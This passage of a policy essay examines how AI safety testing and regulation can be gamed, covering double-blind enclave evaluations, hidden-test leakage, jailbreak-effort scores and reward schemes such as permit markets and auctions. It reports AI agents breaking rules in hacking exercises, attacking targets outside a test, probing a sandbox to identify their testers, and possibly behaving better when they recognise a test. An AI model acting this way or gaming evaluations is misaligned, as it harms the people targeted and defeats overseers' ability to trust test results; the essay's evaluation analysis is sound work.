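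Chen and colleagues also point out that benchmarks and audits are only stand-ins for behaviour in real use, that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that nobody tested whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The researchers checked for lost ability only in maths, general knowledge and following instructions. The ability to follow instructions fell for all ten reported methods. Each drop was small enough to pass the statistical check, but it is unlikely that all ten fell purely by chance.

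Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with less encouraging results. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. Their score was 0 if the stronger model was no better than the weak one and 1 if it reached its full ability. They reached 0.97. On new tasks, the best method scored 0.94 in maths but only 0.47 in coding, and on Claude Sonnet 4 it gained half a point, too little to distinguish from noise.

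This experiment measured how well a training technique works rather than how safely a model behaves, so it isn't a direct counterexample. Still, Anthropic observed that the agents tended to exploit quirks of their particular models and data. These agents had a single measure of success, much like those that worked on one benchmark in Chen and colleagues' later experiment.

### Whether a test needs a causal theory

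Stanovsky and colleagues doubt that a regulator can learn what it needs to know from any collection of benchmarks. A regulator can test only a few cases, so it has to draw conclusions about all the others. They argue that doing so requires a theory of what causes the outcome.

Crash tests rely on physics to predict what will happen at untested speeds. A car that protects people in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30 km/h, because if it stops over the same distance, the average force is only (30/50)², or 36%, as large. Drug trials similarly rely on biology and chemistry. If a patient's weight affects how the body handles a drug, a trial can include people of different weights and doctors can adjust the dose by weight.

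Deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots, has no comparable theory. A model's reply depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody can generally say which features of a prompt determined it. Models also pick up accidental patterns from their training data. Stanovsky and colleagues cite one that tended to answer "yes" to any question containing the words "Do you see a", and another that identified all sports pictures as tennis. A regulator that doesn't know which patterns a model relies on can't choose test questions that represent the untested ones. Increasing the number of requests in the talking toy's test from six to 6,000 would therefore not make it more reliable.

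Mathematical proof isn't a practical substitute for testing. Stanovsky and colleagues note that even checking whether a language model will always begin a sentence with a capital letter is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method for doing it.

Stanovsky and colleagues accept that cars and drugs also fail in unexpected ways, but they argue that scientists can then correct the theory and regulators can change the test. When a chatbot fails, there is no theory to correct. They also argue that even if chatbots usually work well for someone, that person's experience covers a narrow range of uses and guarantees nothing about the rest.

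Another objection is that a benchmark could test models on typical user conversations, regardless of how they work inside. Stanovsky and colleagues answer that developers will keep modifying their models until they pass, and end up relying on accidental features of the benchmark, even if its questions are hidden. This is the same problem as D-hacking, where repeated comparisons on one set of data make a poor model look good.

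That is a strong argument against reusing a test, but it doesn't rule out running a new one. Suppose a tester waits until training has finished, draws 1,000 real conversations at random and finds no failures. The true failure rate in such conversations is probably below 0.3% (at 95% confidence), whatever goes on inside the model. This estimate applies only if future conversations resemble the sample, and they won't if attackers invent new tricks or customers find new uses. A sample of 1,000 is also far too small to rule out a disaster that happens once in ten million conversations. The argument is therefore much stronger for the catastrophic risks that the EU and California regulate than for everyday rudeness or over-refusal.

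The contrast with older technologies is also smaller than it seems. Newton's laws helped engineers predict what would happen at lower speeds, but it took another crash test to reveal the RAV4's weak passenger side. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades because trials showed it was effective, although there is no agreed explanation of how it works. Stanovsky and colleagues claim only that regulators of cars and drugs use the best causal theory available, which may be incomplete.

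Experiments such as Anthropic's offer the beginnings of a theory for AI. If training on replies that give reasons carries over better than training on good behaviour alone, a developer can predict which of two training sets will hold up better. But this is a rule of thumb from one company's models, and Kutasov and colleagues admit that they don't fully understand why several of their methods work, which limits how well they can predict results in new settings.

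Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies models' internal workings, partly to anticipate how training will affect alignment. If this work succeeds, it could supply some of the missing theory. Over the past year, though, the team has shifted from trying to fully understand these mechanisms to research that should help with safety sooner, so a theory as dependable as Newton's laws is probably not close. In the meantime, Stanovsky and colleagues would require human oversight of AI in high-risk uses, no matter how well the model scores.

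### Signs that a score will carry over

A regulator without a causal theory can still look for conditions under which scores have carried over in experiments. The most useful is probably how much the training differed from the test. The model trained on advice and the model trained on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios both misbehaved about 1% of the time, but the first model's score is better evidence of how it will behave in untested situations, because its training included nothing like the test.

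A passing score is also more likely to carry over if the test is broad and a model has to do well on every part of it. China's standard doesn't require this, but Chen and colleagues effectively did by using a geometric mean. Their agents still needed a check on over-refusal, because refusing broadly can improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once.

The test should also resemble the way people will use the model, particularly if it will act as an agent. The evidence for this comes mostly from Anthropic but is fairly consistent. Chat training left problems in agent tasks, and including tools in the training examples helped even when the tools went unused.

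The amount of training data is a poor guide to whether a passing score carries over. In seven of the ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied, methods with larger training sets scored about the same as methods with smaller ones. That finding concerns benchmark scores, but the success of training on 3 million tokens of advice suggests the same is true in untested situations.

A higher score helps only up to a point. For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues took methods from different places in the agents' ranking and ran 100 Petri audits on each. Petri rates misbehaviour from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

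| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Better than about a tenth of methods | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The low-ranked deception method had improved the model's scores on every benchmark the agents worked on, but it made the model significantly worse in the audit. A regulator that accepted any improvement on those benchmarks would have approved it. Moving from the bottom of the ranking to the middle brought nearly all the benefit of moving to the top.

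If this pattern is general, a regulator whose pass mark is already moderately demanding would gain more by adding a different test than by raising the mark. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to establish that the pattern is general. Chen and colleagues suggest that small models with only 30 minutes of training may have reached the limit of how safe they could become, in which case a higher mark might still help with larger models.

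## Tests that are harder to pass without general safety

A pass mark gives a cost-cutting developer a reason to avoid a cheap, fragile method only if that method scores lower on the test. Changing the test can lower that score, as it did when the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) began crash-testing the passenger's side of cars. AI testers have tried hiding their questions, testing a wider range of situations, and attacking models until they find a failure. These changes differ greatly in cost, and developers can get around all of them to some extent.

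### Hiding the questions

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives the basic reason to keep a test secret: a developer that knows the test could train its model to behave safely only on the test's tasks. But an outside tester normally sends its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could read them. The developer may promise not to keep them, but the tester can't easily check. If the tester runs the model on its own computers instead, the developer has to hand over its weights, which are expensive to produce and easy to copy.

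On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial of a way round this. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests in which the tester can't see the model's weights and Google can't see the tester's questions. AVERI, an evaluation institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions from MLCommons, an organisation that runs AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The MLCommons questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed.

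Both sides sent their material to a *secure enclave*, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), *Double Blind Evals*, sets out the procedure:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The tester prepares the questions and any grading code.
2. One of them rents the enclave and starts it. This gives that party the power to switch it off, but no other privileges.
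3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of its software and checks that it matches the software they agreed on.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each party uploads a dummy model or dummy questions for the other to practise with.
5. Both upload the real material. They may black out secret parts of their code.
6. Each party reads and approves the other's code. For the blacked-out parts, a program checks that they use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
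7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever the parties have chosen.

Google saw neither the questions nor the model's replies, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software. AVERI's staff decrypted the replies and graded them.

The enclave adds less than 5% in computing overhead. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacle, and both take people's time for every new pair of organisations. The pilot also ran on a single chip, whereas the largest models need many chips working together.

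The procedure provided less secrecy than it appears to. Google's model relied on proprietary code that the team couldn't replace within the project, so AVERI accepted the set-up without being able to inspect all of the code. An enclave also protects its users only if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't collude. Google was the cloud company here, as well as the model's owner, and it ran the service that verified the enclave's fingerprint. A tester that distrusted Google as the model's owner would still have had to trust it to run the cloud and verify the enclave.

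Enclaves can have ordinary bugs too. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the computer security firm Trail of Bits, describes an audit of a different enclave system, which Meta built to process private messages. The firm found several weaknesses that compromised users' privacy, and Meta fixed them before launch.

The pilot shows that a developer and an outside tester can run a hidden test together. That is an advance on a 2024 trial, which used an old public model and five rows of public data. But the technical report gives no safety scores, so the pilot doesn't show whether a model scores lower when its developer hasn't seen the questions. A regulator would also need to check that the weights in the enclave are the ones the company's customers use.

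### Questions that a developer can imitate

Even perfect secrecy doesn't help much if the developer can write similar questions itself. AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark used in the pilot, covers 12 published categories of hazard, such as violent crime and hate. According to its *Robust Assessment Standard*, MLCommons had suppliers write more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, then split them into a practice test and a hidden official test. It offers the practice prompts for in-house testing and as "seeds and inspiration" for writing more.

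Sharing example test questions is useful because developers need them to find and fix real problems. But a developer could also have a language model write 50,000 prompts in the same style and train its own model on them. That model would then do well on the hidden test without having seen any of its questions.

Comparing scores on the practice and hidden prompts wouldn't reveal whether a developer had trained its model on the benchmark's style. Suppose a model scores 98% on the practice prompts, 97% on the hidden ones, and 88% on prompts about the same hazards by writers who have never seen the benchmark. The one-point gap suggests that the model didn't memorise the practice set, but the nine-point gap between the hidden prompts and the new writers' prompts suggests that it was trained on the benchmark's style. The tester would find that second gap only by hiring the new writers.

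Chen and colleagues' AI agents never saw the test questions either, but the scores alone were enough to guide them to a narrow improvement. The agents' work on a single jailbreak benchmark barely improved scores on the others.

### Announcing the subject or keeping developers guessing

A regulator can also hide which subjects it will test. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, the economist Edward Lazear (2006) studies when this works, using speed traps as the main example. If drivers know where the police are, they slow down there and speed everywhere else. If they don't know, they either obey the limit everywhere or ignore it everywhere, depending on whether the expected fine outweighs the benefit of speeding. Lazear applies the same reasoning to schools.

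Suppose there are 100 kinds of unsafe behaviour, each of which costs a developer $1 million to fix, and a regulator can afford to test 20. The developer pays a penalty for each kind that it fails. If the regulator announces the 20 and the penalty is more than $1 million, the developer fixes those 20. If the regulator chooses them secretly at random, each unfixed kind has a one in five chance of costing the developer the penalty:

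| Kinds tested | Penalty per failure | Fixed if announced | Expected penalty if secret | Fixed if secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | $3 million | 20 | $0.6 million | 0 |
| 20 of 100 | $10 million | 20 | $2 million | 100 |
| 40 of 100 | $3 million | 40 | $1.2 million | 100 |

Keeping a test's coverage secret works much better than disclosing it when the penalty is high or the regulator tests a lot, and much worse otherwise. An earlier version of the paper, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), concludes that schools should define tests clearly for younger children and more vaguely for advanced students. Children who find learning difficult may give up if the exam could cover anything. By analogy, a regulator might need to tell a small chatbot company what the test covers, but could keep this secret from OpenAI or Google.

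Even when a developer is penalized only for missing the pass mark, and not for each failure, keeping the test's contents secret changes how much it has to fix. Suppose there are 100 kinds of failure, each costing $1 million to fix individually, and the developer must pass 18 of the 20 kinds tested. If it knows which 20 will be tested, it can fix 18 of them for $18 million. If it doesn't, it has to fix about 95 of the 100 to have a 95% chance of passing, which would cost $95 million one by one. A general method that fixed the same 95 for $40 million would then be the cheapest way to pass, though it would cost $22 million more than necessary if the test were announced.

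That is the strongest argument for random selection. Companies can still know what the law requires, since the regulator can publish all 100 kinds and hide only which 20 it will draw. AILuminate's secrecy is weaker, because it hides the wording of the questions but tests every category.

When a regulator can neither set high penalties nor run many tests, it may do better to concentrate its tests on some of the models. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, show that occasional bursts of intense policing can be part of the best strategy for minimising crime. In the example with a $3 million penalty, the regulator could pick half of all new models at random, tell their developers in advance, and test 40 kinds of behaviour in each, leaving the other half untested. The total number of tests would stay the same, but developers would fix an average of 50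 kinds instead of 20 or none. The warning would have to come early enough for developers to change their models, and the public would have to accept that half of all models went untested.

### How a hidden test wears out

A developer learns a little about a hidden test each time they see a score. Suppose the test contains 500 harmful prompts that a model should refuse and 500 harmless ones that it should answer. The developer submits 100 versions of a model that can't recognise danger. Each version refuses or answers according to a different arbitrary rule, such as whether the prompt has an even number of letters. By chance, some score slightly above 50% and some slightly below.

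The developer then builds a model that follows the majority vote of the 100 rules, after reversing every rule that scored below 50%. This model will score about 60% on the hidden test, or about 69% with 400 rules and 79% with 1,000. It would still score 50% on new prompts, because it has learned only chance patterns in this test.

For a test with n prompts and k submissions, the false gain in this example is roughly 32 × √(k/n) percentage points, as long as k is well below n. To limit the gain from 100 submissions to one point, the tester would need about 100,000 prompts. Picking the best of the 100 rules would have scored only about 54%. Using earlier scores to build the next version therefore makes a test unreliable much faster than repeated attempts that rely on luck.

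No sensible company would build a model this way, but a developer that keeps whichever training changes raise its score is doing something similar. It starts with better candidates, but some of its improvement will still be false in the same way. An enclave wouldn't prevent this if the developer receives an exact score after every run.

The tester can limit submissions or reveal less. If it rounded scores to the nearest ten points, nearly all the arbitrary rules would come back as 50%, and the developer couldn't tell which ones to reverse. A regulator enforcing a pass mark needs to announce only whether the model passed. But developers also need feedback to fix real faults. The company in Hangzhou that failed its official review, and wasn't clear why, had to guess, which isn't a good way to make a chatbot safer. One compromise is to explain the failures fully and then retest with new questions.

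New questions solve the problem completely if the tester writes them independently of the old ones, but difficult tests take a long time to write. The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra raises cyberattack fears after breaking UK security test* (2026) reports that experts spent five months designing the hardest hacking challenge at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Astra solved it in five hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 of tokens. The challenge tested dangerous capability, and repeated submission wasn't what made it too easy, but the institute still needs a harder one. Ordinary safety questions are much cheaper to write, but the cheapest way to produce them is with another language model, and a developer can just as easily use one to predict them.

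### More wordings, languages and tasks

A broader test takes more work to drill for because it covers more situations. Even small variations can matter. The UK AI Security Institute found in April 2026 that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic a model is. In June it released a test that checks, in five languages and in both text and speech, whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked.

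AILuminate has also grown to 59,624 prompts, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. The ordinary safety tests are in English, French and Chinese, but the jailbreak tests are only in English, so a developer that wanted to pass all of them with as little work as possible could still neglect jailbreaks in French.

Different tests can give opposite impressions of the same model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including in long interactions, and describes it as better aligned. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra carried out forbidden attacks more often than Sol did. The user had asked only for the model to complete a hacking test, but it also attacked targets outside the test. The institute had switched off Astra's hacking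 filters to see what the model would attempt, so the finished product may do better. But a regulator that tested only jailbreaks would have seen an improvement and missed this problem.

Testing 31 risks in ten languages, with five wordings each, in short chats, long conversations and agent tasks, makes 4,650 combinations. A tester can get a good estimate of the average by drawing 1,000 of them at random, but will learn little about any one language. With 100 replies per language and a true rate of 95%, the margin of error for each language is about four percentage points.

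An average can also hide a complete failure in one language, so a broad test probably needs a minimum for each part. But a good model may then miss one minimum by bad luck. If it has a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent parts, its chance of passing all of them is 36%. The tester can reduce this risk by collecting more replies where the result is close. Optstop, a free tool released by the UK AI Security Institute, works in roughly this way, continuing to test where uncertainty is high and stopping where the estimates are precise enough.

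Agent tasks are the most expensive kind of test to run and the easiest to misread. The UK institute gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking exercises with clear rules, and all five sometimes broke the rules to get the answer. The Decoder lists rule-breaking rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. A program that checked only the final answer could count such a run as a success, so a person or another model has to read the record of what the tested model did.

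Agent tests can also cause harm. During what the UK AI Security Institute describes as a routine hacking evaluation, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. The institute has since tightened the security of its tests. Keeping agents away from real systems is sensible, but it makes the tests less like the situations where people will use the models.

### Models that recognise a test

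An enclave hides the questions from the developer, but the model still has to read them. If it can tell that it is being tested, its score may be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere. Suppose a model behaves safely 99% of the time when it recognises a test and 85% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of the test questions, it scores 96.2%, but it behaves safely only 85% of the time with users.

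Test-specific training can teach a model to tell tests from real use, because the model sees many examples in which test-like features appear alongside good behaviour. This may have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Agents can find more clues that they are being tested than chatbots can, because they can look around. In an experiment published in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment. The institute had tried to hide where the agent was, but OpenClaw still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The experiment shows that removing the obvious signs of a test isn't enough. It doesn't show that agents usually investigate or that they behave better afterwards, because the institute had asked what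 an agent could learn about its surroundings.

Testers have responded by making their scenarios more realistic. In work with Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute simulated AI companies' internal use of models for safety research and tested whether four Claude models would sabotage the research. But it is hard to build a simulation that a model can't distinguish from the company work it does every day, and testers have to update the simulation as that work changes.

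The most realistic tests probably come from real records. A tester could take user conversations or past agent tasks, remove the personal details, and see how a new model responds at the same point. This needs the company's cooperation and raises privacy problems. It also works badly for rare disasters, since the records may not contain any attempts to build a biological weapon. The tester would then have to invent one, and a model might recognise an invented scenario as a test.

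### Measuring how hard a safeguard is to break

A tester can measure how much effort it takes to make a model behave badly, instead of checking whether it behaves well. This is useful because every leading model still fails eventually. In its December 2025 trends report, the UK AI Security Institute said it had found *universal jailbreaks*, attacks that work across a wide range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. Every company would have failed a rule that allowed no universal jailbreaks, but ignoring them would have given very different models the same result.

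The institute therefore compares how long its experts need to break each model's safeguards. For one model, they needed 10 minutes and an attack that was already public. A model released six months later took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. Both results concern requests about biological weapons and similar misuse, where companies have worked hardest.

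Progress has been much smaller outside biological misuse. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the institute's red team took about five hours to break one model on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Davies, who leads the team, also found that recent models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours to break. A pass mark of four hours on biology alone would give a developer no reason to improve its safeguards on other subjects.

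Differences in how well AI models resist attacks seem to come mainly from how much companies invest in safeguards. In a public competition to attack AI models, a model's score on difficult science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted the attacks. So a pass mark based on effort would probably make companies spend more on safeguards, because they couldn't rely on their models getting smarter.

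Hacking safeguards held up for a similar time in 2026. The Decoder reports that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. An effort score applies to the version the testers attacked, and companies may change their filters before launch.

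Time is a rough measure, as Davies admits. It depends on who is attacking and on luck. Suppose a team needs seven hours on average and is equally likely to succeed in any hour. If the pass mark were five hours and one team attacked, the developer would have a 49% chance of passing. If four such teams worked separately, the quickest would need an average of only an hour and three quarters. A rule would have to specify how many teams attack, how skilled they are, and whether the score is the quickest time or the average.

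The score also goes out of date. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated attack that can break the best-defended systems, so a safeguard that lasted seven hours against people in 2025 might have failed much sooner a few months later. Once somebody publishes a working attack, the next person needs only minutes to break the safeguard. Testers can partly address this by rerunning old attacks on each new model, as OpenAI says it did for Astra.

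The largest companies can easily afford thorough stress testing, but a small developer might not be able to. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that cost about $1 million, excluding pay for any human experts.

A tester can also stress a model by training a copy of it on a fixed amount of additional text and then repeating the safety test. This can distinguish methods that look identical on an ordinary test. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, for example, a pass mark applied after retraining would have ruled out suppression but not data filtering. Retraining also takes fairly little compute, at least for small models.

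The result depends on what the tester retrains the model to do. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that filtering dangerous material out of the training data worked well for models that analyse proteins, but that the protection did not necessarily survive further training. A developer could also prepare its model to resist retraining on the tester's particular text but not on other text, so the tester should vary the text and keep it secret.

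Retraining matters most for models whose weights anyone can download. Davies' team found these about 15 times easier to break than closed models. A single pass mark for the effort needed to break a model would therefore be either very easy for closed models to meet or out of reach for most open ones.

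## Rewards for results above the pass mark

Even a hidden, varied and demanding test gives a developer no reason to improve a model that already passes. A government can create that reason by paying for each further gain in safety or charging for each remaining failure, but the effect depends heavily on what the government measures.

The three invented methods from earlier show why. Suppose the government pays a developer $0.2 million per percentage point, which is what each point of safety in untested cases saves the public. The table shows the reward minus the method's cost, in millions of dollars, for two ways of measuring safety:

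| Method | Cost | Gain if the reward follows the test score | Gain if the reward follows safety in untested cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (scores 94, safe in 60% of untested cases) | 1 | 17.8 | 11 |
| B (scores 93, safe in 85%) | 3 | 15.6 | 14 |
| C (scores 96, safe in 92%) | 8 | 11.2 | 10.4 |

With the first reward, the developer picks A. Raising that reward never leads it to B, because above $3.5 million per point it switches straight from A to C. With the second reward, it picks B, which is best for society. Nobody can test every case, so a real reward has to rely on a substitute measure, such as a new test by an outsider.

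### Forms the reward can take

Publishing grades costs a government the least because customers supply the reward, as car buyers did when they favoured models with good crash ratings. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) cite the Future of Life Institute's AI safety index as a practical example in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*. The index averages experts' marks for areas including benchmark results, resistance to attacks, privacy and preparation for extreme risks.

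Grades usually come in steps, and each step acts as another pass mark. If an A starts at 95, a developer at 94 has a strong reason to gain one more point, while a developer at 91 has very little. Japan's tax breaks for cleaner cars used fuel-economy standards that depended on a car's weight. Nakamura and Nakayama found that cars whose makers had adjusted the weight to cross a threshold gained 31% in relative market share.

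Tradable credits avoid such steps. As *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) explains, a pollution credit programme sets a baseline for every company. Companies that pollute less earn credits for the difference, and those that pollute more have to buy them. The paper proposes a related trading scheme for computing use, but credits could in principle cover safety too. With a baseline of 5 unsafe replies per 100 test questions, a developer with 2 would earn 3 credits and a developer with 8 would have to buy 3.

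Credits for results above the pass mark make sense only if one company's improvement can make up for another's failures. That is roughly true of rude replies, but one company's very polite chatbot does nothing to offset another's that helps somebody build a biological weapon. Credits for AI would therefore need a strict minimum standard for dangerous subjects.

A government could also charge developers fees based on the risk they pose. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory programme in which developers pay these fees and the government covers AI disasters too large for private insurers. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risks under a scoring method meant to reward honest answers. If their estimate of the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster fell from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, a fee equal to the expected harm would fall from $10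 million to $5 million. Such a fee could reflect far more than a test score, but its accuracy would depend on experts' guesses about events that have never happened.

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues study licences whose value depends on test results in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026). Suppose a developer pays $9 million to enter the market, and its licence lets it earn $10 million times the share of its test replies that are acceptable. If its true rate of acceptable replies is 95%, it expects a profit of $0.5 million. If the rate is 89%, it expects a loss of $0.1 million, so it stays out. Under an ordinary 90% pass mark, a developer with the 89% rate might have entered and hoped to pass by luck.

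Singh and colleagues prove that a licence scheme can attract every compliant developer and deter all others only if mixing non-compliant models always gives another non-compliant model. (Mathematically, the set of test results that break the rule must be closed and convex.) Rules with several requirements often fail this condition. Suppose a rule limits both unsafe replies and over-refusal to 10%. One model has rates of 2% and 16%, and another has 16% and 2%, so both fail. A service that picks between them at random for each question has a rate of 9% for each and passes, although the developer hasn't improved either model. A regulator could tighten the rule to exclude these mixtures, but it would then also reject an honest developer with a single model at 9% and 9%.

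Lighter oversight is another possible reward. The US Food and Drug Administration offers faster review for important drugs, and an AI regulator could do the same for unusually safe models. This would cost the government little and could be worth a lot to a developer racing its competitors. But the developer with the best score may be the one that has gamed the test most, so the regulator should shorten the wait for approval and keep the testing just as thorough.

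### What power plants did when extra removal paid

A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, from the exhaust of a coal-fired power plant. In 1977 Congress decided that most new coal plants had to remove 90% of their sulphur dioxide, or 70% if their emissions were already very low. The rule was written as a pass mark, but only a scrubber could meet it, so in practice it also prescribed the equipment. Congress intended this because it wanted to protect miners' jobs in states with high-sulphur coal, and the rule made it harder for plants to comply by switching to cleaner coal.

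The 1990 Clean Air Act amendments repealed the 90% requirement and created a permit market. From 1995, the dirtiest plants needed a permit for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted, and they could sell any permits they didn't use. Suppose a plant would emit 50,000 tons a year without a scrubber. A scrubber that removes 95% of this instead of 90% cuts the plant's emissions from 5,000 tons to 2,500. Under the old rule, the plant gained nothing from the extra reduction, but at $100 per permit, roughly the price in the 1990s, it gains $250,000 a year.

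Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, compared scrubbers from before and after the change, using government surveys of power plants from 1985 to 1997. Of the 41 scrubbers that plants installed under the 90% rule, 18 removed exactly 90% and seven removed more. Most of the rest belonged to plants that had to remove only 70%. Of the 26 installed in the 1990s outside the old rules, 19 removed at least 95%.

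Popp also wanted to know whether inventors had changed what they worked on. He counted American patents on sulphur dioxide control and combined them into a stock of knowledge, in which each patent takes time to spread and later becomes outdated. In his main calculation, a patent has its greatest effect after four years. He then estimated how this stock affected the removal rates of 180 scrubbers, allowing for differences in regulation, the sulphur content of the coal and the price of low-sulphur coal. He estimated its effect on operating costs in a similar way.

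| Effect of an average patent after four years | Patents from before the permit system | Patents from the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Removal rate of a new scrubber | Up 0.0003 percentage points | Up 0.024 points |
| Operating cost of a scrubber | Down $4,077 | Down $6,445 |

Inventors produced about 66 patents a year in the later period, and each year's patents were enough to raise removal by 1.58 points. The earlier patents had raised it by about 0.02 points, but a year's worth of them, about 71, would have cut the average scrubber's annual running cost of $3.05 million by roughly $290,000.

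The total number of patents fell after 1990, so the permit market seems to have changed the direction of research without increasing the amount of it. Under the old rule, power companies had a financial reason to want cheaper scrubbers but not more effective ones. An AI developer with a pass mark has the same reason to look for cheaper ways to reach it.

Popp's estimate for the later patents is less certain than it looks because it rests on few new scrubbers. The stock of 1990s patents also grew year by year, so anything else that steadily improved scrubbers during the decade could be mistaken for an effect of the patents.

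### A more mixed picture

*Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) gives more credit to the older rules. The best scrubbers already removed 95% of sulfur dioxide by 1989. The capital cost of a standard scrubber halved over about 20 years, mostly before the 1990 law. Inventors filed at most four relevant patents a year before 1970, when Congress provided for national standards, and at least 76 a year afterwards.

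These findings conflict with Popp's less than they seem to, because Taylor and colleagues look at what the best equipment could do, while Popp looks at what plants installed. Under the old rule, many plants bought a 90% scrubber even when better ones existed, so the permit market may have worked mainly by giving them a reason to buy the better ones. Popp did check whether earlier inventions had just been slow to spread. Even assuming that a patent took 17 years to reach its full effect, Popp found that the earlier patents had almost no effect on removal.

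Getting AI developers to use existing safety methods would be valuable in itself. Filtering dangerous material out of training data, for example, needs no new invention, but a developer that can pass without filtering has little reason to do it.

*Policy Innovation Impacts on Scrubber Electricity Usage* (Lange and Bellas, 2006) describes the evidence on costs as mixed. Lange and Bellas had earlier found a single improvement in scrubber costs shortly after 1990 and no progress before it. Their 2006 study found that permit trading made no difference to how much electricity scrubbers used, but that plants in states that had opened their electricity markets to competition cut this use by about 30–45%. Under the older system, regulators set electricity prices according to costs, so savings probably went to customers. In a competitive market, the plant could keep them. Rewards for AI safety likewise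 have to reach the company that can make the improvement.

The reward also has to be large enough to encourage invention. Forecasters expected permits to cost $250–350 per ton at first, but the price fell to around $100 because many plants found it cheaper to switch to low-sulphur coal. In a later study of two American permit markets, which Berkeley Lab summarises, Taylor found that patenting peaked before the programmes began and dropped once trading started. Low permit prices had led inventors to expect lower returns from their work, and the government didn't tighten the limits in response.

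Calel, in *Adopt or Innovate*, similarly writes that past permit markets mostly led companies to adopt techniques that were already available. But *Low-carbon innovation induced by emissions trading in China* reports a significant increase in innovation by companies covered by China's carbon markets.

Popp also mentions that if regulators raise the standard whenever a company shows it can do better, companies may have a reason not to find out whether they can. A reward for exceeding the pass mark can offset this, but only if developers trust that the reward will last.

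### An auction for safer models

Bornstein and colleagues propose a competition among AI developers. The regulator first announces a minimum safety level, a deadline and a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Each developer decides how much to spend on safety and submits its model. The regulator tests the models, rejects any below the minimum and pairs the others at random. All the paired models can go on sale, and the developer of the safer one in each pair also receives the premium.

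Economists call this an all-pay auction because the losers pay too. A developer's bid is the money it has spent making its model safer, and it can't recover that money if it loses.

With a plain pass mark, every developer that takes part spends just enough to pass. In the auction this can't last, because if everyone else stopped at the minimum, a developer could win the premium by spending slightly more. Bornstein and colleagues prove that there is an equilibrium, a set of strategies that no developer can improve on by changing its own, in which each spends

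p + v × F(v) − (the area under F from 0 to v)

Here p is the cost of reaching the minimum, v is what the premium is worth to the developer, and F(v) is the probability that a rival values it less. The amount is more than p if the premium is worth anything to the developer.

Suppose reaching the minimum costs $20 million, and developers know only that a rival's value for the premium is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10 million. The formula then becomes 20 + v²/20. Two firms that would both enter the market anyway would behave like this (amounts in millions of dollars):

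| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the premium | 4 | 8 |
| Total spending on safety | 20.8 | 23.2 |
| Chance of winning, before it knows its rival | 40% | 80% |
| Expected premium minus extra spending | 0.8 | 3.2 |

Firm 2 wins this pairing. It had no reason to spend less, because matching Firm 1's $20.8 million would have cut its chance of winning to 40% and its expected gain to $2.4 million. It could have guaranteed a win by spending $25 million, but then it would have gained only $3 million.

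The auction can be expensive for the government. On average, each such pair of firms spends a combined $3.3 million above the minimum, and the premium is worth $6.7 million to the winner. If the premium costs the government that much to provide, the government pays about $2 for each extra dollar of safety spending. Rewarding the winner with faster approval instead could cost much less.

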